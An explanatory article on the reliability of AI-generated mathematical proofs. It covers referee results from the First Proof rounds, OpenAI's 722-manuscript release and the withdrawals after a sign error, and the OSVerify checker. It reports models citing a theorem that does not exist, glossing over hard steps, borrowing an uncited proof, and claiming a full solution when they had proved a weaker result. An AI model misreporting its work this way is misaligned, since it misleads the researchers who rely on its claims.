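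Referees repeatedly found proofs that spelled out the easy steps in great detail and passed quickly over the difficult one, often with a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a citation that did not support it. The crudest example was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 4, a problem contributed by Larry Guth. The solution cited a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem, attributed it to a paper by Guth, and deduced the answer in a few lines. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem.

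The second round also produced better evidence of borrowing than Problem 1089 did. Richard Schwartz based Problem 2 on his own recent theorem about Möbius bands, the one-sided loops made by joining the ends of a strip of paper after a half twist. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof. ProofCouncil did not cite him, but it used his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The referees passed all three solutions because the mathematics was sound, though they said that a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's immediately.

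Abouzaid and colleagues do not say how many hours the referees worked. The referees met at Harvard on June 4 and 5 and finished grading by June 8. With two or three readers per solution, each referee read about three or four proofs of up to twelve pages. If they did most of the reading in those two days, they spent roughly four to six hours on each proof, somewhat less than the eight to ten hours that Greiffenhagen's interviewees gave for an ordinary paper. But these papers were shorter, and in many of their comments the referees compare a submission with the human proof. Having that proof must have saved them time.

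Repairing a proof could take much longer than judging it. One referee thought an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite ProofCouncil's attempt at Problem 10. Abouzaid and colleagues do not report that any verdict was later reversed.

### Why the failure rates differ

| Test | Systems | Proofs graded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems, December 2025 | Aletheia | 200 | 137 (68.5%), or 187 (93.5%) counting proofs of the wrong problem |
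| First Proof, round one, February 2026 | Two newer versions of Aletheia | 12 | 3 (25%) |
| First Proof, round two, June 2026 | Four systems | 39 | 22 (56%) |
| First Proof, round three, October 2026 | Five systems | About 45 | About 22 (49%) |

The last row uses scores from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and three other systems solved four, three and none. One of the five systems declined to answer five problems, so the total is 45 answers if the other four answered all ten.

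Aletheia's failure rates of 68.5% and, two months later, 25% are not directly comparable because they come from different problems. The model and the agent had both improved, but a change of problems alone can move the rate a long way. Suppose the same verifier checks two sets of answers, passing every correct proof and one in five wrong ones. If 60 of 700 answers are correct, it passes those 60 and 128 wrong ones, so 68% of what it passes is wrong. If five of ten answers are correct, it passes those five and one wrong one, so 17% of what it passes is wrong. The 25% rate is also based on only twelve proofs of six problems, and Google DeepMind's team organized the grading of its own system.

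First Proof's choice of problems both raises and lowers the failure rate. Before the second round, the contributors tried their problems on several leading models with a limit of 30 minutes, and none of those models solved any of the final ten, which made the set harder. But every problem also had a known proof of at most eight pages, which isn't guaranteed for an Erdős problem. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on a random sample of conjectures from mathematicians' papers, which should be closer to the open problems people care about.

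The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. In at least five of the 19 solutions rejected in round two, the model had said its answer was only partial. Without those, experts failed 17 of 34, or half. That rate is more relevant to someone with a proof that a model presents as complete, but it describes models from spring 2026. Between June and October, ProofCouncil went from passing six of nine attempts to nine of ten, and OpenAI's entry went from five of ten to seven of ten with a newer model. The two sets of problems were different, but the gains are consistent with the general improvement in models.

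None of these rates applies directly to announced results. Companies choose which proofs to announce, usually after their own staff or outside experts have read them, and by the summer of 2026 often after a Lean check as well. Announced proofs should therefore fail less often than unselected ones. How much less often depends on the quality of the screening, which outsiders seldom see.

### What the graders disagreed about

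The graders disagreed about how much a proof may leave out. Five mathematicians read Aletheia's first solution to Erdős Problem 1051, which relied at an important point on "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". Four accepted this as common knowledge, and the fifth marked the proof incorrect. They could not agree after arguing about it, so Feng and colleagues used the output of another run in their paper. Barreto has since formalized the published solution in Lean, which confirms that it is correct but does not resolve the dispute over the first version.

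In First Proof's second round, the referees debated whether ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 deserved rejection or major revisions, either of which would have counted as a failure. The solution relied on a supposedly known fact that is not in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, but agreed that proving it would take substantial work.

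*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) gives a rough measure of how often the referees disagreed. Its test set for automated checkers leaves out one error-ridden system and includes only the second-round solutions on which the referees agreed. That leaves 16 proofs, 13 flawed and three correct. If the omitted system was Momus, as seems likely, the other three had submitted 29 solutions, of which 13 failed and 16 passed. The number of failures is the same in both counts, which suggests that the referees agreed about every failure and disagreed over passing solutions, where the choice was often between "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions".

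Specialists who read an AI proof closely mostly find the same gaps, and they seldom disagree about an outright error once someone has pointed it out. Their verdicts differ when a proof omits a step that is probably true. Referees often trust a human author with such a step, but that trust is misplaced with a model's proof, because "standard arguments" may stand for a routine calculation or for the one thing the model could not prove. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's organizers, told Howlett that some errors were ones no human who knew the vocabulary would make. A referee who checks the places where a human would go wrong may therefore miss them.

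Graders can also agree because they all missed the same error. A referee can prove a step false with a counterexample, but a verdict of "correct" means only that nobody found an error. Organizers could measure how often experts miss errors by planting known ones in sound AI proofs and mixing these with unaltered proofs. Neither the Gemini study nor the first two rounds of First Proof did this, so their results are a much better measure of how often AI proofs fail than of how often experts miss errors.

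## OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and the withdrawals that followed

In October 2026, specialists graded about 45 AI solutions in the third round of First Proof. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, more than half of which had no formal proof of their main result. It withdrew three of them the next day.

### What OpenAI released

According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the manuscripts reported progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. OpenAI grouped them into 372 families. Liu notes that the company credited them all to "OpenAI" and named no human authors.

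OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an unreleased internal model. It links to the announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations, so the same model probably produced the results in both. The average result took roughly as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), OpenAI said the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, which means it claimed progress on about one in eleven. Giving the number of attempts was an improvement on August, when OpenAI released ten results without it. But the number doesn't show how many of the other 3,600 or so attempts produced nothing and how many produced a proof that OpenAI rejected.

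*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 40 families in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics. Some of the manuscripts claimed major results. One concerns a faster way to multiply large matrices. Doubling the number of rows and columns multiplies the work by 7 with Strassen's method, by about 5.2 with the best method known in 2024, and by about 4.8 with the method OpenAI claimed. Another manuscript states that five colors are not enough to color the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colors. Aubrey de Grey had ruled out four colors in 2018.

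Liu mentions two more, a theorem about Kakeya sets in four dimensions and a "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length 1 in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, and the question is whether it must still have full dimension. Liu thinks many of the claimed results would be milestones in their fields if correct.

### Checks before the release

The only check OpenAI describes in its announcement is formal verification in Lean. The company said it was sharing formal proofs of "many" of the results and would add more as it obtained them. *OpenAI Math Collection* quotes a warning in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." The announcement does not mention any mathematician reading the manuscripts before they went online.

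By contrast, nine mathematicians verified OpenAI's May disproof of the unit distance conjecture and wrote an explanation of it, as Liu recounts. Giving each of the 372 results nine readers would have taken more than 3,300 people, or a few hundred if each person read about ten results.

For advice on how to publish the manuscripts, OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent body at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The company said it had drawn on the group's public recommendations. It put the manuscripts in its own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but said it was still looking for community-hosted alternatives that would meet the group's guidelines. It also set up procedures for revising papers and correcting citations, which the August release had lacked, and promised better citations and clearer writing in future.

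OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. For most of the others, a reader who doubted a step could consult only the manuscript.

### The sign error

The error was in a manuscript on the algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds. An abelian variety is a higher-dimensional relative of the surface of a doughnut, and an eightfold has eight dimensions, each measured by a complex number. Polynomial equations define smaller pieces of such a space. Mathematicians assign each piece a "class", which records how it sits inside the space and stays the same if the piece moves or bends a little.

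Every class that comes from polynomial equations passes a certain numerical test. The Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize Problems, states that, conversely, every class with rational coefficients that passes the test is a combination of classes that come from polynomial equations. Such a combination is called algebraic.

Weil classes are a natural place to try the conjecture. Cao recounts in *André Weil and the Hodge Conjecture* that in the 1960s David Mumford found a four-dimensional abelian variety with classes that pass the test but cannot be built from the simplest pieces, which have one dimension less than the space. In 1965 John Tate told André Weil about it, and Weil saw that Mumford's example belonged to a whole family. The varieties in this family have an extra symmetry that sorts their directions into two equal groups, four and four for an eightfold.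 This balance guarantees that the classes pass the test, but it does not supply any polynomial equations, so somebody still has to show that the classes come from such equations.

OpenAI claimed to have done this for eightfolds that meet a further condition, called "split". The argument used an existing theorem that applies only if a certain count is zero. The model got zero because it took one sign in the count as +1, when the correct sign was −1.

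Suppose, as an invented example, that the count is 6 − s × 6, where s is either +1 or −1. If s is +1, the count is 0 and the theorem applies. If s is −1, the count is 12 and the theorem gives no information. The definitions, the theorem and the deductions that follow can all be right even if the sign is wrong, so a reader who trusts the sign will find the argument convincing.

Mathematicians make this mistake too. Signs in such calculations often come from an expression like (−1)ᵏ, where k is the number of times one has swapped two quantities, so miscounting by one reverses the sign. A referee has to redo the calculation to notice the error, because the wrong sign looks as plausible as the right one.

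Two other manuscripts used a construction that the error invalidated, so OpenAI withdrew them as well. When a paper relies on an object constructed in another paper, its results about that object are unproven if the construction fails, even if its own reasoning is sound. Someone who refereed only the second paper might well have approved it.

A result that depends on other manuscripts in this way is also less certain than its own proof. Suppose three manuscripts each have a 95% chance of being sound on their own, and the third relies on the other two. If errors are independent, the chance that the third result holds is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%.

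Lean would probably have exposed the error, because the model would have had to prove that the count is zero before applying the theorem, and no such proof exists if the definitions are right. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a formal proof of its main result.

Despite the withdrawal, these Weil classes may still be algebraic, as the Hodge conjecture implies. OpenAI's policy is to withdraw a paper when it cannot fix the error, so it presumably had no other argument that they are algebraic.

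### Eighteen days before release and one day after

| Date | Event | Days since the manuscript's date |
|---|---|---|
| September 18 | Date on the manuscript about Weil classes | 0 |
| October 6 | OpenAI releases it with the other 721 | 18 |
| October 7 | OpenAI withdraws it and the two dependent manuscripts | 19 |

The time to correction, counted from the release, was less than a day. OpenAI had already had the faulty proof for 18 days by then. In that time, either nobody examined it closely, someone did and missed the error, or someone noticed the error but the warning did not reach the people preparing the release.

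OpenAI did not say who found the error. A specialist may have recognized the problem and written to the company, or OpenAI's staff may have kept checking after the release, perhaps with an AI system. The company changed more than a dozen other manuscripts within about two days, which looks more like a systematic review than a series of letters from readers, though this is a guess. Because the finder is unknown, the quick correction can't be credited to outside experts.

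### The fourteen revisions

OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts without withdrawing them. According to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, the revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and updated a citation.

These faults vary widely in seriousness. A repaired proof had a gap when OpenAI released it, but the theorem still held. A corrected statement may have been false as first written. A clearer assumption may only state what specialists would have taken for granted, or it may show that the theorem covers fewer cases than a reader would have thought. An outdated reference does not affect the mathematics. At least three manuscripts, and probably fewer than 17, therefore had a real mathematical fault.

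OpenAI narrowed a secondary claim in a manuscript on a question posed by the geometer Simon Donaldson. Authors often add such claims at the end of a paper, saying that the method also covers other cases, and tend to check them less carefully than the main theorem. For instance, a hypothetical paper might prove a theorem in dimension four and add that the same argument works in every higher dimension, when it works only in the even ones.

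If Lean has verified a paper's main theorem, readers can reasonably trust the theorem but not the remarks after it, which the formal proof does not cover.

### What the withdrawal rate leaves out

Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Verge, gives OpenAI's figure of 300 main results with formal proofs out of 719 manuscripts, the number left from the original 722 after the withdrawals.

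| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | 3 of 722 | 0.4% |
| Withdrawn or revised | 17 of 722 | 2.4% |
| Withdrawn, among those without a formal proof of the main result | 3 of 422 | 0.7% |
| Main result formally proved, among those remaining | about 300 of 719 | 42% |

The 0.4% withdrawal rate measures something different from the failure rate in First Proof, where experts read every solution and failed about half of those they graded. The October rate reflects only the faults that people noticed within a day or two, in a collection that nobody could have read in that time.

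How much it understates the true rate depends on how many manuscripts had a careful reader, and nobody has published that number. Suppose specialists had closely read 60 of the 422 manuscripts without a formal proof, and only the three withdrawn ones among those 60 were bad. The failure rate would then be 5%, and the unread manuscripts would contain about 18 more failures if they were of similar quality. If specialists had instead read all 422 and missed nothing, the rate would be 0.7%. The withdrawals fit either case, but the second is hard to believe because Liu reports that an AI checker, OSVerify, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints.

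The manuscripts without formal proofs are also unlikely to be representative of the 722. A manuscript may lack a formal proof because nobody had tried to write one yet, because Mathlib does not contain the theory it needs, or because the attempt failed at a step that was wrong. Errors should therefore be more common in this group than in the whole collection, both because it may include these failed attempts and because Lean has ruled out errors in the other 300.

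Three could also be considered too high a count, because there was only one sign error. It was in one manuscript, and the other two failed because they relied on that manuscript. A count of one is better for measuring how often the model makes a fatal error, but three is more useful to a mathematician who wants to use a theorem from the collection. The theorem fails whether the error is in its own proof or in a result it relies on.

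### The record after October

In November Liu repeated the totals from Retraction Watch's October report, three withdrawals and 14 revisions. Those totals don't show what happened after that report. The news reports cover only the first few days, so a count for December would have to start from the repository's history file, where OpenAI logs withdrawals and revisions.

Liu also still wrote "if correct" about the largest claims. One of them, a quasi-Riemann hypothesis, has gained support. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the primes, lie on a single line. A quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker statement that there are none in some strip of fixed width at the edge of the region where they could lie. Liu also reports that on November 20 Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which implies the weaker statement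 for the zeta function.

That settles whether the statement is true, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's proof is correct. The manuscript could still contain an error as bad as the one about Weil classes, and people have less reason to look for it now that a stronger theorem has been proved. Errors in such superseded proofs may never be found, so a count of corrections would miss them.

If OpenAI adds formal proofs as promised, the number of doubtful results should gradually fall. Readers will still have to check that each formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, as with the Navier–Stokes result.

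### Whether to publish proofs that nobody has checked

According to 金融界, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians, tried to correct errors promptly and withdrew papers it could not fix. The spokesperson described this as an iterative process, like work on other research manuscripts.

Much of this is fair. Mathematicians do post papers before peer review and withdraw some of them. OpenAI warned that the unformalized results might have problems and attached an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn paper. Many human authors have been slower to admit their mistakes and less open about them. Holding back all 722 manuscripts until specialists had approved them would also have delayed the use of hundreds of correct theorems, perhaps for years.

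The comparison is weaker on authorship. Referees rely on an author who knows the proof, but OpenAI named no one who had read a given manuscript and would take responsibility for it. The iterative process therefore began a step earlier than usual, before anyone had read the manuscript carefully.

That reading takes longer than producing the proof did. A result took the model the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking on average, while the mathematicians Greiffenhagen interviewed put the average time to referee one paper at eight to ten hours. At about two manuscripts per result, a specialist would need 16 to 20 hours to referee what the model produced in three. Referees have always worked unpaid, but authors could not previously produce papers faster than referees could read them.

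According to Signal Desk, the objection is that the work of checking falls on everyone else and that the release harms the careers of the people affected. More than three dozen mathematicians described the release to The Verge in words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal". For example, a doctoral student who has spent two years on one of the 372 problems might now find a claimed solution that nobody has confirmed. If it is right, the student needs a new thesis topic. If it is wrong, the student may have to spend months finding the error before anyone will believe the problem is still open.

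OpenAI said it would fund workshops, conferences and special programs on the major results that AI produces. This would pay for some of the work, mostly on results that specialists would have wanted to study anyway, and is less likely to cover minor theorems in unfashionable fields.

The Association for Human Mathematics, which mathematicians founded in September 2026 to defend mathematics as a human activity, objected on broader grounds that would apply even if all 722 manuscripts were correct. In a statement on October 7, it said that mathematicians had not asked for this work and that releasing more than 700 documents at once was a display of power, not of scholarship. Tao shared the statement, which also urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

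The sign error gives some support to both sides. If an outside reader found it, publication worked as OpenAI says it should, because the reader caught within a day an error that OpenAI had missed for 18 days. But that reader also did OpenAI's checking for it. If OpenAI's own staff or software found the error, the company could have run the same check before October 6, and the release only gave it a deadline.

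As a compromise, OpenAI could have published the about 300 manuscripts whose main results Lean had accepted and added the others as they passed. None of the three withdrawn papers would have appeared. Specialists would still have had to judge what was new, but they would not have had to search the main proofs for faulty steps. Papers in subjects that Mathlib barely covers would have been delayed for a long time. These subjects probably include the geometry of Weil classes, where a formal proof might first require writing years of other people's theorems in Lean.

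A boycott like the one the Association proposed would make the problem worse for the manuscripts already online. If specialists refuse to read them, only OpenAI, Lean or other AI systems can check the more than 400 that lack a formal proof.

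## AI checkers, and the number of proofs waiting to be checked

OpenAI's October manuscripts added to an already growing number of unchecked proofs. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) collected all 32,944 mathematics papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between March 1 and August 20, 2026. The share of papers disclosing that an AI system had contributed to the mathematics itself rose from 1.39% in March to 14.09% in August.

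### How fast the pile is growing

Jin and colleagues converted each paper to plain text and had the model GPT-5.6 Terra fill in a questionnaire about it, supporting each answer with a quotation from the paper. They counted AI use as substantive if the system had helped construct a proof, formulate a problem, or formalize or verify an argument, or had contributed to the research in a similar way. They did not count polishing the language, writing code or finding references. Of the 1,712 papers with substantive use, 1,225 reported that AI had helped construct a proof.

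The study can count only the AI use that authors disclose, so some of the rise may come from authors disclosing AI use more often rather than using AI more. Volunteers had not finished checking a sample of the model's answers by hand. The August figures stop at the 20th. The study also does not assess whether any proof is correct. It labels 510 of 717 records of named open problems as fully resolved based solely on the authors' descriptions.

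Between March and July, the number of papers with substantive AI use rose more than sixfold, from 73 to 470, while the total number of papers rose by only 23%. Mathematicians would have written some of the AI-assisted papers anyway, so an increase in such papers does not necessarily mean a longer queue. In the first 20 days of August, 445 papers reported AI help with a proof. Refereeing them would still have kept 30 to 40 people busy full time for those three weeks, at the eight to ten hours per paper that Greiffenhagen's interviewees estimated.

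Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical training now post papers of 100 to 200 pages in which an AI system has generated, checked and written up the proof. He said of such a paper that "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it."

Experts may not want to read even a leading company's papers. *Blog posts from 2026* (2026), a mathematician's blog, reported in mid-November that most people the blogger had talked to were in no particular rush to read OpenAI's October papers. Some were debating whether anyone needed to decipher them at all. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao has suggested building separate places for such work, including a library of rough, automatically generated proofs that people then refine.

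### How OSVerify looks for errors

Another response is to have an AI system read the proofs first. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents OSVerify, a checker developed at Stanford that divides the work between two agents. The proposer looks for possible errors, and the validator judges each alleged error separately.

The proposer starts with the whole proof, splits it into two parts, and normally splits each of those once more. This gives up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole, the halves and the quarters. The proposer looks for errors in each piece but still has access to the problem and the complete proof. Without the rest of the proof, it might object to a symbol that the author had defined ten pages earlier.

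The validator receives the problem, the proof and one alleged error. It classifies the error as not real, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the proof. In the main experiments, it did this 16 times for each alleged error. OSVerify rejects the proof if the share of "serious" verdicts on any one error reaches a chosen threshold. For example, if the threshold is 10 out of 16 and the proposer's three alleged errors get 2, 5 and 14 "serious" verdicts, OSVerify rejects the proof because of the third.

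OSVerify relies on the idea that confirming a particular error is easier than finding one. Nie and colleagues tested this with the model gpt-oss-120b on solutions to the First Proof problems. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.68 at telling valid solutions from invalid ones, and 0.90 at telling which alleged errors were serious.

A simpler method is voting, in which a model judges the whole proof many times and a program counts the rejections. Extra readings eventually stop helping. If the model misses a certain error in nine readings out of ten, more readings only measure that 10% detection rate more precisely. If it also rejects a valid proof in one reading out of ten, no threshold for the number of rejections can separate the flawed proof from the valid one.

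### Two rates for judging a checker

Nie and colleagues measure the share of invalid proofs that the checker rejects and the share of valid proofs that it wrongly rejects. The first should be high, and the second should be low because a wrongly rejected proof may be a lost discovery.

Suppose a checker reads 100 AI proofs, of which 20 are valid and 80 invalid. It rejects 60 of the invalid proofs (75%) and one of the valid ones (5%). Experts then have 39 proofs to read instead of 100, which saves about 550 hours at nine hours per proof.

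Of those 39 proofs, 20 are still invalid. This checker is useful for sorting proofs, but a pass from it is weak evidence that a proof is correct. Overall accuracy would be a misleading measure, because a checker that rejected all 100 proofs would be right 80% of the time but would reject every valid one. Nie and colleagues instead limit wrongful rejections and measure how many invalid proofs a method can reject within that limit.

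### Results on the First Proof problems

The test used solutions to First Proof's first twenty problems. Human experts had judged 59 of the solutions invalid and 35 valid. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected when it was allowed to wrongly reject at most 5% of the valid ones.

| Method | With gpt-oss-120b | With GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| One AI judge | 0% | 0% |
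| Voting, 16 judgments | 35.9% | 42.6% |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 60.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 62.3% | Not reported |

The single judge wrongly rejected more than 5% of the valid solutions. It could stay within the 5% limit on such errors only by passing every solution, so it scores zero. At a limit of 10%, it rejected about 43% of the invalid solutions with either model.

With gpt-oss-120b, voting would leave experts about 38 of the 59 invalid solutions to read. OSVerify would leave about 25, which is about a third fewer but still roughly two in five of the invalid ones.

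Nie and colleagues deliberately chose weak models because the latest ones might solve the problems themselves, whereas a checker in research often has to judge proofs beyond its own ability. Both models came out before the First Proof problems, so they could not have seen the answers in training. The test therefore compares methods fairly, but it does not show how many errors OSVerify would catch with a current model.

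The test may overstate accuracy for two reasons. First, Nie and colleagues set the rejection threshold using the valid solutions in the test itself, but someone with a new proof has to set it beforehand. Second, the test had only 35 valid solutions, so the 5% limit on wrongful rejections allowed just one. A checker that wrongly rejects 10% of valid proofs in the long run would still have about a one-in-eight chance of meeting that limit.

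### Mistakes in research papers

To check research papers, the developers ran OSVerify with much stronger models. They gave it eleven OpenAI preprints, which Liu cites as part of the October release. The preprints concern central problems such as Kakeya sets in four dimensions and the quantum geometric Langlands program. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the papers' main conclusions still held after revision.

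This makes the October collection look carelessly written in its details, but its main claims may still be right. Eleven papers are too few to tell us much about how common fatal errors are. If one in five such papers had a fatal error, a random sample of eleven would contain none about one time in twelve.

The best-documented case is a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which is about elliptic curves. These curves are given by cubic equations, and each one with rational coefficients has a standard map from a modular curve. The Manin constant compares two natural ways of setting a scale on the elliptic curve. Manin conjectured that it is always 1 or −1 for a suitably chosen map.

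In *On The Manin Constant*, Chi, Liu and Nie (2026) describe how they obtained their proof with AI systems. The first attempt, on October 3, was a statement mismatch. The AI agents claimed to have solved the conjecture, but the three mathematicians saw that the agents had proved only that the constant divides the degree of the map. If the degree were 12, the constant could still be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12, with either sign.

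Later prompts led to a full proof. Chi then ran twelve separate checks of a draft with Codex (using GPT-6 Astra) and Claude Opus 5.5, and none reported a mistake. When Liu ran OSVerify on the older model GPT-5.6 Sol, it found a mistake. The draft stated that a certain infinite series has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve over the p-adic numbers, a number system built around a prime p. Many p-adic numbers are not rational, and if a curve's equation contains such numbers, the coefficients of its series are generally not all rational either. OSVerify suggested a correction for the three affected places. A further run on GPT-6 Astra found no other mistakes.

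All twelve checks missed the mistake. If each had independently had an even chance of catching it, that would happen only about once in 4,000 times. The checks must therefore have had a low chance of catching it or shared a weakness, and in either case a thirteenth check of the same kind would have added little. OSVerify caught the mistake with an older model, which suggests that its procedure made the difference, though one success could be luck.

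Liu describes another case in which the errors were more serious. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture by Joel Kamnitzer, and Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify caught a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors. OSVerify then found another error that again invalidated the proof.

All these reports come from the tool's developers. Liu co-wrote both the OSVerify paper and the Manin paper, and wrote the notes that describe the other cases. Developers tend to report the cases where their tool did well. As of early December 2026, no outside group seems to have published a test of OSVerify. Such a test should include ordinary papers not chosen for their errors, and count false alarms as well as mistakes found.

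### What other checkers have found

Some evidence about AI checkers comes from a proof written without AI. On November 20, the president of the American Mathematical Society, Ravi Vakil, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had spent about twelve years on it, and Brian Conrad, who had been Masullo's adviser at Stanford, had already spent months reading the draft. Some eight hours after posting it, Vakil wrote in an update that a number of readers, using various AI models, had reported problems to him (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

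According to 凤凰网's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on a summary by the mathematician John Baez, one important calculation may be wrong and an inference fails. The part meant to derive the final conclusion contained only placeholder text.

The comparison between eight hours and several months is less damaging to Conrad than it looks. Masullo said he knew the draft contained many errors and had planned to spend about another year on it. Vakil posted it early only because Alpöge had announced his own proof that day. Conrad may have already known about some of the problems, and the missing ending was easy to notice without AI. Still, the readers found specific faults in a very long paper within hours, which few people could do unaided.

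Checkers also raise false alarms. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two of the authors reviewed 29 reported errors that an AI checker had flagged in AI-written proofs of classical propositions, and confirmed 26. The other three proofs were correct, but the checker had compared them with a longer human proof that also covered cubes and treated the missing case as a gap, although the proposition did not require it. Apart from a random sample of other proofs, the two reviewers saw only what the checker had flagged, so their count is little evidence of how many errors it missed.

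*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviews 18 assessments of the ten results that OpenAI released in August, and finds that no report of a substantive error in a main result survived further examination. One assessment wrongly reported that something in an argument was reversed. The typeset source showed that a bar over a symbol had disappeared when software extracted the text from the PDF. AI checkers can make the same mistake, and Liu advises users to give them the source files instead of PDFs.

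### Extending expert detection or replacing it

Checkers arguably extend what experts can do, because they can examine every part of a proof, including the standard steps that referees tend to skip and routine calculations like the one with the sign error about Weil classes. They can then direct the expert to a particular line. An expert can judge in a few minutes whether a series has rational coefficients, but might need days to notice that the question matters.

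Checkers can also help correct human work. Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify found mistakes in papers already published in leading journals, and that the papers' authors revised them. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of machine-learning papers rather than mathematics, reports that an AI checker proposed correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified.

The opposing case is that experts will stop looking for errors themselves and will examine only what a checker flags. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 proofs each contain one fatal error. A checker flags 60 of the errors, and experts who read every proof in full would catch 70. If the checker and the experts miss errors independently, experts who read everything and also use the checker's reports will catch 88, made up of the 60 it flagged and 70% of the 40 it missed. But if they read only the flagged passages, they will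 catch at most 60, fewer than the 70 they would have caught without the checker.

The misses are unlikely to be independent. The same models often write the proofs and check them, and a model that makes a false step when writing a proof may miss it when checking. The figure of 88 would then be too high. In the worst case, the checker finds only errors that the experts would have found anyway, and the total stays at 70.

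Rerunning a checker on proofs from a system that already uses it provides almost no new evidence. Liu describes a combination of OSVerify with Rethlas, an agent that keeps revising a proof until its verifier accepts it. Every finished proof from this system has passed OSVerify, including any wrong proof whose error OSVerify cannot detect, so the proofs need a separate check. The developers used such a combination to prove three open statements related to the Langlands program, and human experts then confirmed the proofs.

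Using an AI checker in place of a human reader is a real loss only if an expert would otherwise have read the proof. Without an AI checker, nobody would read the 200-page papers that Bloom describes, and probably hundreds of the October manuscripts would also go unread. The danger is greater for a paper on an important problem, where an AI report with no errors listed could lead the one qualified referee to spend two hours on the paper instead of ten.

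Some authors are already suitably cautious about AI checks. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n^2) Steps* (2026) presents a proof that was developed with OpenAI's Codex in about four days and then went through two outside AI-assisted audits. The paper treats agreement among AI agents as a reason for further checking, not as proof. It calls itself preliminary and asks readers to report errors.

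A trial with planted errors could show which effect is stronger. Researchers could give two groups of experts the same proofs containing these errors, and give one group a checker's report that misses some of them. If that group finds fewer of the unreported errors than the other, the checker is replacing the experts' own checking rather than adding to it. Nobody seems to have published such a trial for mathematical proofs.

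### The Riemann hypothesis proof, certified before anyone had read it

A formal proof, when available, avoids this dispute. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean without a readable paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The certificate answers four questions Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out about a week earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

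| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the intended problem? | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem is exactly Mathlib's |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

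The independent checkers matter because Lean has had a soundness bug, which could let it accept a false proof. Different people wrote the checkers in different programming languages, so the same bug is unlikely to affect them all. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, also come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is consistent.

People therefore had to judge only the short statement and the reliability of the programs, not the argument itself, which nobody could have followed in a day. Alpöge first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives about 60,000 pages. That is as long as 2,000 papers of 30 pages each, which would take one referee eight to ten years of full-time work. Alpöge expects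 most of the length to prove unnecessary.

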